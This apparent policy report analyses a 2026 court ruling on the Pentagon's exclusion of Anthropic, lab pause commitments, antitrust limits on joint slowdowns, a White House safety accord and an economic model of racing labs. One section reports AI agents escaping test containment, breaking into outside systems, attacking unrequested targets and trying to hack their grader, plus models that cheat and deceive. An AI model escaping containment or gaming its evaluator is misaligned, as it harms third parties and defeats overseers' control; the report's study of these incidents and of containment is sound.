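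The two courts drew different conclusions from the Pentagon's decision to keep negotiating after Anthropic published its views on AI safety. The majority inferred that officials did not mind the speech and had excluded the company for refusing a contract term they considered essential. Lin thought officials would have signed a deal once they had finished punishing Anthropic in public. The government's case is stronger for the years before 2026, when Anthropic campaigned for AI safety and kept its contracts. It is weaker for February, given what Hegseth and Michael wrote at the time.

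The courts also disagreed about harm. The majority doubted that the label had damaged Anthropic's reputation, because the company's valuation had passed $900 billion, according to National Law Review. Lin gave little weight to growth that came after her injunction. Both views have some merit, since the section 4713 exclusion was in force throughout but Hegseth's much wider ban was not.

The majority, citing the war with Iran, accepted that the Pentagon could exclude Anthropic first and hear its objections later. Five weeks earlier, the D.C. Circuit had ruled that the Pentagon should have given Hesai, a Chinese maker of laser sensors, notice before calling it a "Chinese military company". Lin relied on that decision. Urgency might explain why the two rulings differ, but the Pentagon gave itself six months to stop using Claude.

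Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. At the hearing in May she had called the Pentagon's conduct "spectacular overreach", according to Whitford (2026). She read the general phrase "otherwise manipulate" as taking its meaning from the hostile acts listed before it. She warned that a contractor with an unwelcome restriction would now have to "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat".

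The wording gives the majority some support, because Congress attached "maliciously" to only one item in the list and wrote "any person" where the older law has "adversary". But every software company arranges, operates and controls its own product. If that counts as manipulation, the definition excludes almost nobody, and only the other findings the secretary must make can limit the power. The majority was lenient about those too, letting Hegseth choose a "clean break" over checking each use of Claude separately, so Henderson's reading seems safer.

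### What remains in force

The section 4713 exclusion still stands, so Pentagon contractors must not use Claude in their work on contracts that include it. The standard clause covers products used "as part of the performance of the contract", but it's unclear whether that includes, for example, an accounting tool that runs on Claude. National Law Review predicts that some contractors will drop Anthropic entirely to avoid this uncertainty, which would shift more business to rivals than the law requires.

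Lin's permanent injunction bars the agencies in her case from acting on the section 3252 designation, Trump's instruction to stop using Claude, or Hegseth's wider ban. The government had appealed her preliminary order, but both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. A second article in National Law Review, written after the September decision, reported no further action in the California case.

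On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, before either the same three judges or the full court. CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding* quotes the company's argument that the majority had turned a law about hostile foreigners into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor". Anthropic also said the ruling conflicted with the court's own due process decisions, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. On 18 November the government urged the court to refuse, arguing that the case raised no legal question of broad importance, as Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*.

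Full-court rehearings are rare, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thought one likely because the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a weak basis for a forecast, though the dissent and the conflict with California improve Anthropic's chances. The case could also go to the Supreme Court.

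### Does the law require equal treatment?

Neither ruling obliges the Pentagon to offer competing suppliers the same terms. Lin held that the government had deprived Anthropic, without a hearing, of its right to be considered for government contracts on the same footing as other companies. That right does not entitle a company to the deal a competitor got. Anthropic's argument that the government had discriminated against its viewpoint came closer to a claim of unequal treatment, but Lin had already ruled for the company on retaliation and did not decide that argument.

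She did consider some evidence about other suppliers. At the meeting on 24 February, Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had "many other vendors" that had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto. This helps explain why the Pentagon preferred those vendors, but not why it also had to declare Anthropic a security risk.

The more telling comparison is with OpenAI, which secured limits on surveillance the day before Hegseth signed the letters. Lin's ruling mentions OpenAI's deal only in describing a leaked memo in which Amodei attacked it, and she gave the memo no weight because it became public after the designation. The contracts remain secret, so Anthropic would have struggled to prove that a rival had received terms Anthropic was refused. Such proof might not have helped in Washington, because if the only question is what one company's product can do, it is no defence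 that another company's product is similar.

### The industry's objection and the government's reply

CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in the Washington case, said the ruling turned a protection against foreign spying into a "potentially coercive mechanism for federal procurement". Lawyers gave examples of more ordinary suppliers that the ruling could affect. National Law Review noted that a software company able to cut off a customer for not paying could now count as a risk, as could any developer that sends out updates. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) raises the case of a logistics contractor that refuses to send staff into a war zone without enough protection.

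The definition is broad enough to cover these examples, but that does not mean the Pentagon would use it that way, and an official would still have to find that exclusion was necessary for national security. The Anthropic case is some evidence, however, that officials will use a vague power against a company that annoys them.

The government replies that a military buyer must be able to depend on what it buys. Michael welcomed the ruling because "no private company will insert their opinions in the chain of command". Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, made a more careful case in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. He accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but said Lin had overlooked the uncertainty a vendor creates when it keeps control over lawful military uses of a critical system.

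This is a good reason to buy from another supplier, which Lin's order allowed. The Pentagon's best reason for going further is that Claude also reached it through other contractors, so ending its own contract with Anthropic would not have removed the model. Lin answered that Michael never raised this problem in his memo and that ordinary procurement rules already restrict subcontracting with barred firms. The government should have had to explain why those rules were not enough.

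On 20 November, Michael told CNBC that Anthropic's terms forbade using Claude for battlefield management and weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). That is broader than the dispute in the California record, which shows only two restrictions still contested, on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. If the Pentagon's real objection is to the terms Michael described, rivals cannot tell from the litigation which limits it would accept.

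### What a rival would risk

If the Pentagon wanted a filter removed and OpenAI refused, officials could say under the September ruling that the filter lets OpenAI control how the product works and deny the military a function. OpenAI's reasons for the filter would not matter. Officials would also have to state in writing that exclusion was necessary and that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available, but the majority accepted a brief version of those findings from Hegseth. OpenAI could respond only after the exclusion took effect. It would have to challenge the exclusion in the D.C. Circuit, where the September ruling is binding unless the full court or the Supreme Court overturns it.

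OpenAI is in one respect more exposed than Anthropic was. It keeps its models in its own cloud and can block requests as they arrive, whereas Anthropic could not alter Claude or see the military's prompts once the model was running on government systems. OpenAI's design lets it enforce its limits, but it also fits the majority's definition more closely. OpenAI is safe for now because the Pentagon agreed to the arrangement, but that could change when the contract comes up for renewal.

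Google reportedly lets the government ask for changes to its safety settings, so it has fewer requests to refuse. xAI has published no limits. The ruling therefore favours developers that leave control with the customer and gives other developers a reason to replace firm prohibitions with statements of intent.

Declining military work would not remove the risk either, because a defence contractor might build the developer's model into its own software. A developer can still criticise the Pentagon, but that criticism gives it little protection once it has also refused a contract term. Officials have presumably learned to cite the refused term in future memos and leave out the press coverage.

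The cost of refusing would vary greatly between companies. Anthropic told Lin that the full set of measures would cut its revenue from defence contractors and related customers by 50 to 100 percent, but most of its customers had nothing to do with the military. Google could absorb such a loss even more easily. A start-up that depends on defence contracts, as Reflection may come to do, probably could not afford to refuse.

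## Proposals to slow down together and the White House accord, August to December 2026

The September ruling on the Pentagon exclusion gives developers a reason to loosen their limits on military customers, and competition gives them a reason to loosen all their limits. Both OpenAI and Anthropic have made some of their safety promises conditional on what their rivals do.

### Promises that depend on rivals

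In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause training if its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities, whatever other developers did. In February 2026 it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. In a June essay on recursive self-improvement (AI that designs its own successor), it argued against pausing alone. Its main argument, quoted in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026), was that a pause by one lab "would change who the front-runner is" without starting the wider deliberation that is missing. Anthropic added that it expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier did the same and could prove it.

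OpenAI's condition works in the opposite direction. Under its April 2025 safety framework, it could relax its own requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment, and check that it did not meaningfully add to the risk of severe harm. Felstead (2026) notes in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* that OpenAI's charter also contains an older promise to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project that comes close to building human-level AI before OpenAI does.

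| Promise | What triggers it | What the developer would do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 (dropped in 2026) | Its own safeguards fall behind | Pause alone |
| Anthropic, June 2026 | Rivals near the frontier verifiably slow down | Slow down or pause too |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Possibly relax its own requirements |
| OpenAI's charter | A safety-conscious project nears human-level AI first | Stop competing and help |

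A reasonable argument for OpenAI's clause is that if a rival already sells a dangerous capability without protection, strict safeguards on OpenAI's version will annoy its customers and stop few attackers, who can use the rival's model. But OpenAI would judge whether the rival's safeguards were comparable, and it has a commercial interest in the answer.

Anthropic's condition for pausing limits what a government can achieve by acting against one lab. If Washington ordered only OpenAI to stop training, Anthropic's offer to pause would not apply, because Anthropic considers a pause credible only if several well-funded labs in more than one country stop under the same conditions and check on one another.

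The objection to this reasoning is that every leading lab can use it. In January, thezvi complained in *On The Adolescence of Technology* that Amodei had in effect affirmed a commitment to racing by stating that others would go ahead regardless. If each company believes that about the rest and acts on it, they will all go ahead.

A public statement organised by the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, went further on 18 November, the day Anthropic priced its shares. It called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" on the grounds that the company warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the February decision. According to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026), the signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster, and included the computer scientist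 Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. The organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

Amodei's defence is that a careful company at the front can lead its competitors to be more careful. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice had attracted them, after which those companies usually took an interest in the practice. He concedes that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. On the day Anthropic promised to admit outside evaluators, OpenAI did too, which is some evidence that a careful company influences its competitors. The February decision is evidence against this, because the competitors' pace changed Anthropic's policy.

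### OpenAI stops twice

Events at OpenAI partly tested whether one lab can stop alone. In July one of its agents, running on two OpenAI models, escaped from a sealed test environment and broke into several outside systems, including Hugging Face. In *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report that Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July before it knew who was responsible. OpenAI came forward five days later and said it had deliberately left safeguards off during the test. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked three companies after a misunderstanding with a testing partner left the test connected to the internet.

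On 18 August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model improves by trial and reward (Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules*, 2026). A research model still gained limited internet access in September, and OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October.

According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), frontier training now runs without a live internet connection, the company's strongest models continually test the barriers around it, and a central system can cut off a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. OpenAI resumed once it had made these repairs to its containment system, so the pauses are weak evidence of whether a lab would stop for months because of a risk it did not know how to fix.

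No rival appears to have paused alongside OpenAI. The ground it lost was probably small. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has found that the length of software task an AI system can complete doubles roughly every four months. At that rate, twelve days is a tenth of a doubling, so a rival that kept working would have gained about

$$2^{12/120} - 1 \approx 7\%$$

in task length. Adding the August pause brings the figure to about 16%, which is too high, since only some of the work stopped then. The calculation also assumes that progress depends on the calendar alone, whereas researchers can analyse old results while the computers are idle.

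The commercial cost was smaller still. Both pauses covered work on future models, so customers kept access to existing ones and no business moved to Anthropic or Google. By contrast, Anthropic had lost sales as well as time during its eighteen days without Claude Fable 5.

### The case for slowing together

In late July, more than 1,100 AI lab employees, including Amodei and several chief scientists, asked the US government to support an international effort to pace AI development, according to The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026). They acknowledged the "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow".

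Amodei made the full argument on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), giving two reasons for changing his mind. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. Also, in the Hugging Face break-in, a swarm of agents had attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program that graded their work. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

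He thought that the calls for a pause in 2023 had made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. Current models do cheat and deceive, so an extra year or two of study might greatly reduce the risk. Pacing in his sense would not stop training. Companies would take enough time to make each model safe, and outsiders would confirm that they had. He proposed three steps:

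1. Each frontier developer gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's. Anthropic committed to this at once, without waiting for the others.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress. Some of this would need government support because of antitrust law.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, including China, as far as they can verify compliance.

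Unilateral restraint cannot replace the second step. If one lab spends an extra year studying its models while its rivals build stronger ones, the public ends up using the rivals' models. If all of them wait, each can do the research without falling behind.

OpenAI agreed with much of this. In June it had published a blueprint for a federal framework, which *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) examined provision by provision for Congress. Altman now said that OpenAI too would give evaluators employee-like access, and welcomed "a federal framework that sets consistent safety requirements" (Los Angeles Times, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk also responded favourably that day.

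Musk supported the proposal but thought research itself was unlikely to slow. He said companies could still hold back new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Holding back a release protects against criminals who would misuse the model, but it does not address Amodei's first worry, because a lab can use an unreleased model to build the next one, and OpenAI's and Anthropic's break-ins both happened during testing.

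### The case against

Dave Karpf, a critic of the industry's manifestos, agreed that a commercial race makes the dangers worse but objected to who was proposing to manage it. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he noted that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the Canadian developer Cohere, described the proposal as the latest attempt by Silicon Valley's incumbents to shape regulation in their favour, and wrote that the rules for such an important technology "cannot be written by a small group of commercially aligned companies" (The Indian Express, *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*).

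Gomez's fear is more convincing about some rules than others. Required audits, paperwork and outside evaluators are fixed costs, which favour the leaders. A limit on the pace of new capabilities would restrain whoever is in front, and a smaller company could use the time to catch up. That changes if the leaders also decide who may join the talks, or if the limit applies to everyone's progress and not just to the frontier, because followers would then be legally required to stay behind.

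Others objected that the labs were asking Washington to stop work they could stop themselves. Amodei answers that the labs face a collective-action problem. That is a good argument when applied to a long slowdown, but a less persuasive excuse for doing nothing in the meantime, as his own decision to bring in evaluators shows.

Amodei needed help from the American and Chinese governments, but neither was receptive. Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and Chinese state media portrayed the plan as an attempt to hold China back, according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Amodei had put coordination with China last, but his plan was open from the start to the objection that American labs would slow down while Chinese labs did not.

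### The antitrust suit

On 18 September, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in Northern California. They alleged that the companies had illegally agreed to slow down, which would make their subscriptions worth less. They want to represent paying subscribers nationwide. According to Huamani (2026), *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, the plaintiffs date most of the alleged coordination to 12 September, when the chief executives answered Amodei's essay, but trace its beginnings to the July staff statement.

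The subscribers accept that any one company may slow down for safety and that companies may ask Congress or the White House for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). They object to what the complaint calls a "shortcut", in which the companies replace individual accountability with collective restraint.

That concession weakens part of their case, since the July statement was a request to the government, and American law generally protects competitors who petition officials together. The exchange on 12 September is better evidence, but agreeing in public that a slowdown would be good is not the same as agreeing to slow down. Altman endorsed the idea, and Musk doubted that research would slow at all. OpenAI's second pause began two days after the suit, but a security failure caused it, and the other defendants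 do not seem to have joined it. The subscribers would need evidence of commitments to slow down, and nobody has published any.

### What antitrust law allows now

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh the benefits of an agreement between competitors against its harms, an approach called the rule of reason. But they condemn a few kinds of agreement, including agreements to limit output, without considering any justification. Felstead, who studies antitrust and AI at the Center for Law & AI Risk, fears that a joint pause would be condemned this way, because it is an agreement by direct competitors not to develop and sell products.

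Even if a court weighed the benefits, it might not accept safety as a defense for the companies. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court called this argument an assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Frontier AI may differ because many of the people at risk are not customers, but a court might not accept that distinction, and a company that lost would have to pay three times the damages.

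Much other cooperation is already lawful. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's publicly released models. A 2014 statement by the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) says that companies can usually share technical information about cyber threats without raising antitrust concerns. A law on joint research requires courts to judge such work under the rule of reason and limits damages to the actual loss, though it doesn't cover agreements that restrict output.

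| Cooperation | Position today | What an exemption would add |
|---|---|---|
| One lab slows down by its own decision | Lawful, because there is no agreement | Nothing |
| Labs share details of attacks and vulnerabilities | Usually lawful, with an exemption for cyber threats | Certainty about threats outside cybersecurity |
| Labs test models together or write safety standards | Courts weigh benefits against harms | Protection from lawsuits, especially over unreleased models |
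| Labs agree to pause or to cap their progress | May be illegal whatever the reason | Permission to do it |

Most of the disagreement is about the last row. Amodei wanted "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief lobbyist, said that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had been working on safety for several weeks and needed no waiver to talk about it. Both may be right, because exchanging information about an attack is very different from agreeing when to release a model.

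Felstead describes a compromise proposed by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. Each lab would contract separately with the same auditor and make no promise to the other labs. The auditor would test each lab's models and trigger a pause when one failed. Felstead thinks this is easier to defend than a direct agreement but still risky, because one company's failed test would hold back another company's product. Features that make a pause believable, such as verification and penalties for cheating, also help a plaintiff prove there was an agreement.

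### "Moat-digging"

The administration's most quoted reply came from FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, who told an audience in Washington that "regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging," according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. He meant that the leading developers would protect their position with rules that newcomers could not meet and then stop competing with one another. He was giving a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic.

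Officials from both parties doubted the labs needed special treatment. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, offered a meeting to any frontier lab with a specific concern. Jonathan Kanter, who held the post under Biden, said the law does not prohibit legitimate cooperation on safety. Lina Khan, Ferguson's predecessor at the FTC, argued that existing laws already covered dangerous or defective products.

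They are right about most safety work, and Evan Miller of the law firm Vinson & Elkins agrees that the debate understates how much the labs can already do (Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*). But officials can only promise not to bring a case themselves. Private plaintiffs can still sue, as the four subscribers did, and so can state attorneys general. New federal guidance might persuade a judge but would not bind one. Amodei was therefore probably right that the companies need a change in the law for a joint pause.

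Ferguson's suspicion applies most strongly to a broad exemption. Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, reported on 7 October that AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for one that would let them coordinate a slowdown. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported that senators had secured a narrower exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* described resistance from lawmakers and smaller technology companies who feared that a waiver would strengthen the largest developers.

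Felstead would amend the joint-research law to allow a pause only after a specific trigger, such as the discovery of a dangerous capability, and only for a limited time under outside review. That would address much of the complaint about moats if small developers can take part. His simpler alternative, though the least likely to happen soon, is for Congress to order developers to stop at defined thresholds. Companies that obey a statute are not conspiring, so they would need no exemption, and the leaders would not be writing the rule alone.

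### The White House accord

The companies got common controls but no limit on the pace of AI development. On 29 September, two days before OpenAI's second pause was due to end, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI, with executives from six companies. According to Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary*, Amodei signed for Anthropic, Musk for xAI, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Sundar Pichai for Google, Greg Brockman for OpenAI and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia.

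The accord asks each company for four layers of control:

1. Controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training as well as after release, particularly around cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats. They must also ensure that models do not break into technical systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and gets problems fixed.
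3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that makes its own assessment of the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company acts on them.

The first layer also covers training, which the June executive order left out. The third layer resembles Amodei's first step, though an auditor visiting to check controls need not have an employee's daily access. Nothing in the accord corresponds to his second step. The six companies agreed to meet regularly and develop safety standards, which a court would probably judge under the rule of reason. They did not agree to limit anyone's progress.

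Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, according to a headline in The Next Web. Both train their own models but also resell models from OpenAI and Anthropic, so the accord indirectly covers part of their business. Cohere, Reflection and the Chinese developers are also outside the accord. Customers of these companies have no comparable assurance, although a company without a frontier model also poses fewer of the dangers the accord addresses.

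Trump called the accord morally binding (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*), but it creates no legal requirement or penalty. It also appoints no common auditor and prescribes no testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Each company therefore chooses and pays its own outside assessor. Companies also choose and pay their financial auditors, but the law sets the standards for those audits, and an auditor can lose its licence.

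The signatories could still face consequences for breaking their word. A regulator can treat a false public promise as deception, and the FTC's chairman sits on the task force that oversees the accord. A company that ignored the task force would also know how quickly Commerce had switched off Claude Fable 5. Lau and colleagues note that in July the administration had considered a firmer measure, an independent regulator for AI models that would take advice from the industry.

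The accord contained no dates until 3 December, when the task force met the six companies. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets out what they agreed:

| By | What each company is to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up an in-house safety team, engage an outside auditor, and announce a plan with dates for its technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt its own minimum standards for the controls and, if possible, convene the board committee |

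These are mostly deadlines for starting work. A company must hire an auditor by the end of the year, but the list sets no date for finishing the audit and doesn't require the company to publish the findings. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* quotes the White House as saying only that each company "will aim to" have its board committee meet. Each company writes its own minimum standards, so in February 2027 Meta and OpenAI could both fully meet the accord with very different controls.

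### The same terms for companies of different sizes

The cost is minor for the six signatories. If the team, the auditor and the controls cost $40 million a year, OpenAI, whose annualised revenue passed $40 billion in August, would spend about 0.1% of its revenue on them. A start-up with sales of $200 million would spend 20%. Nobody is asking start-ups to do this yet, but the signed text says that it may eventually make sense to turn the four layers into law, and a law that copied them word for word would have the effect that Gomez fears.

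The FRONTIER Act, introduced in Congress on 23 July, would set duties according to what a system can do. Companies training the most capable models would have to publish risk plans, report incidents and submit to independent reviews, while companies that only use other developers' models would have the lightest duties, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). A small company with a very powerful model would still have the full duties, which is reasonable, because its size would not make the model safer. The bill's sponsors have linked it to a provision that would override, for three years, state laws on how developers build models. That provision has drawn the most opposition.

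The accord also requires more new work from some of the six companies than from others. Anthropic had embedded evaluators at work by November, and OpenAI had agreements with four outside assessors, so both had done much of what the third layer requires before there were deadlines. Meta and SpaceX may have more left to do. The fourth layer is a weaker constraint at a company like Meta, where Zuckerberg controls most of the votes and can replace the directors on an independent committee.

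The accord's text does not single out Anthropic, which has accepted the same four layers of control as OpenAI, Google and SpaceX. But those three can sell their models for the Pentagon's classified networks, while the Pentagon still excludes Anthropic. Amodei signed four days after the appeals court in Washington upheld the exclusion, and signing did not change it. Emil Michael, whose memo supported the exclusion, was still defending it on television in November. He is a vice chair of the task force and attended the December meeting.

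## What economic models say about restraining one lab

The White House accord puts no limit on how fast its signatories develop AI, and neither the Pentagon nor the Commerce Department has limited Anthropic's research. Economists have begun to model what such a limit would do. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams that each decide how much safety to give up to finish first. The chance of disaster depends on how much safety the winner gave up. In most cases, more teams and more hostility between them make disaster more likely. Disaster also becomes more likely when teams know how capable their rivals are, because a leader that sees a rival close behind has a reason to cut corners.

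### A prize for speed and a shared danger

A newer paper by an economist at Texas A&M University, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), gives a numerical model of a race of this kind between three identical labs. The labs go through a "takeoff period", which starts with an AI that can automate the engineering work of machine learning and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab devotes 5% of its computing power to safety research and divides the rest between making its models more capable and serving customers. It chooses the share for capability research once and keeps it for the whole period. At 50%, which counts as full speed, the takeoff period lasts 18 months.

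A year of delay gives safety research time to cut the danger at every later stage to about 36% of what it would have been. But a slower lab also spends more months running each dangerous model, so delay helps only if the gain from safety research outweighs the longer exposure, as it does with Gan's baseline numbers. Delay is also harder to achieve than it may seem, because computing power doubles every six months. A lab that halves its research share, from 50% to 25%, arrives only about four months later.

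Two things make the labs go faster than they would if they chose their pace together. First, a catastrophe at any lab wipes out the value of all three, but each lab weighs only its own loss. Second, an early lab is more likely to win a commercial prize. A year's head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5, so a lab a year ahead of both rivals wins 55% of the time. The losers keep the basic value of their businesses unless there is a catastrophe.

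### When a lab accepts a month's delay

The danger adds up over the takeoff period to a total, H, and the probability of catastrophe is $1 - e^{-H}$. A racing lab accepts one more month of delay only if

$$V \ge Nr + \kappa(N-1)\pi$$

- V is the value of a month, meaning how much one more month of delay lowers H along a lab's path. A value of 1% lowers it by 0.01.
- N is the number of labs.
- r is the monthly discount rate, the fraction by which a payoff loses value when it comes a month later.
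- κ measures how much the contest rewards speed. A month's head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by $e^{\kappa}$.
- π is the prize's share of the industry's final value, $\Pi/(\Pi + NB)$. Here Π is the prize and B is what each surviving lab keeps whether or not it wins.

Suppose one lab speeds up enough to arrive a month sooner. Each lab produces one Nth of the industry's danger, so this raises the total by V/N. The lab gains r because its payoff comes sooner and κ(N−1)π/N because its odds of winning improve. It stops speeding up when the added danger equals the total gain, and multiplying both sides by N gives the condition.

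Gan sets N at 3, r at 0.25%, κ at 0.075 and π at one half, which makes the prize worth three times B. The first term is then 3 × 0.25% = 0.75% and the second is 0.075 × 2 × 0.5 = 7.5%, for a total of about 8.3% a month. Under a common rule, the labs arrive together, so none gains on the others, and the rule accounts for the danger to all of them. The condition becomes V ≥ r, or 0.25% a month. A racing lab therefore needs about 33 times as much safety to accept a month's delay as the three labs would if they decided together.

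| Case | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three labs, with no advantage in the contest from speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule that may add at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Two labs racing | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
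| Four or five labs racing | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

The common rule in the third row is close to a ban on capability research for almost six years, far stricter than anything in the accord. It would also suit the labs, since the calculation leaves out customers and everyone else a catastrophe would harm.

Gan chose κ so that the three labs would spend 50% of their computing power on research, and the contest accounts for whatever discounting and the neglected danger leave unexplained. The 7.5% therefore does not measure how much real labs care about being first. But the calculation does show that, if the other inputs are right, discounting and the neglected danger are much too weak to explain such a fast race.

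### When one lab slows down alone

Gan then holds one lab to a lower research share and lets the other two choose their best response.

| Restrained lab's research share | Rivals' research share | Risk if one lab slows | Risk if all three adopt that share | Part of the common rule's benefit achieved by one lab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% (the common-rule pace) | 35% | 57% | 6% | 27% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 28% |
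| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 30% |

If one lab slows to the pace a common rule would set, its rivals cut research from 50% to 35%. The risk falls from 75% to 57%, which is 27% of the reduction a common rule would achieve.

Little of that fall in risk comes from the rivals' response. Total danger in the model is the average of the three labs' contributions, which are about 1.39 for a lab at full speed and 0.06 for one at the common-rule pace. If one lab slows to that pace and the other two stay at full speed, the average is 0.94, which gives a risk of 61%. The rivals' slowdown lowers the risk by about four more percentage points.

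The lab that slows down arrives about four years after the others, and under the contest formula its chance of winning the prize falls from a third to roughly 1%. A voluntary pledge to slow down would therefore be hard to keep.

Rivals need not slow down at all. When one lab drops back, each of the others becomes likelier to win, which affects them in two ways. They have more to lose in a catastrophe, which is a reason for caution. But the contest between those still in front is also closer to even, so each month of lead changes the odds more, which is a reason to hurry. In response to a small restraint, rivals speed up if

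$$\Pi/B < N(N-2)$$

and slow down if the prize is larger than that. With three labs the threshold is 3, exactly the ratio that Gan assumes, so rivals ignore a small restraint and slow down only for a large one. If the prize were worth no more than B, they would speed up a little. The threshold is zero for two labs, 8 for four and 15 for five. One lab's restraint is therefore more likely to backfire in a crowded field, unless the prize is enormous.

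### A government cap on one lab, or its removal

Gan does not discuss government action against a single lab, so this application extends the paper. A cap on one lab's research would put its rivals in the same position as voluntary restraint does. The government could stop the lab from abandoning the restraint halfway, but the risk would still be 57% even if the cap almost halted that lab's research. Holding all three labs to 10% would reduce the risk to 52%.

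Removing a lab resembles going from three racers to two. The share of computing power spent on research falls from 50% to 11%, the takeoff period grows from 18 to 27.7 months, and the risk drops from 75% to 53%. Removal works better than the cap, which is odd because a lab that spends 0.06% of its computing power on research has nearly left the race.

The difference arises because the baseline keeps the industry's total danger at a given research share the same however many labs there are, so each of two survivors accounts for half of it instead of a third. The value a month must have before they accept delay therefore falls from 8.3% to 5%. In another version Gan gives, each lab's danger stays the same when another leaves, and the figure falls only to 7.5%. That is almost the same as for the rivals of a lab capped at 0.06%, and the risk should also end up close to 57%. This version seems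 the better guide to a real removal, because closing Anthropic would not make OpenAI's research more dangerous.

The model also assumes that closing one lab doesn't change the computing power of the others. In practice, the remaining labs would compete for the closed lab's chips, engineers and customers, and would probably go faster as a result.

The Pentagon exclusion and the Commerce order fit neither case, since they limited the use of Claude and not Anthropic's research. OpenAI's brief pauses come closer to fitting. In the model, customer revenue doesn't affect the labs' decisions, so the exclusion and the order would not change any lab's speed. In reality, lost sales leave a lab with less money for research.

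### What the model implies for the White House accord

Gan argues that the accord will not slow the race because each lab can still spend as much as it likes on research and gains as much as before from speeding up. Turning the accord's controls and audits into law would not change this.

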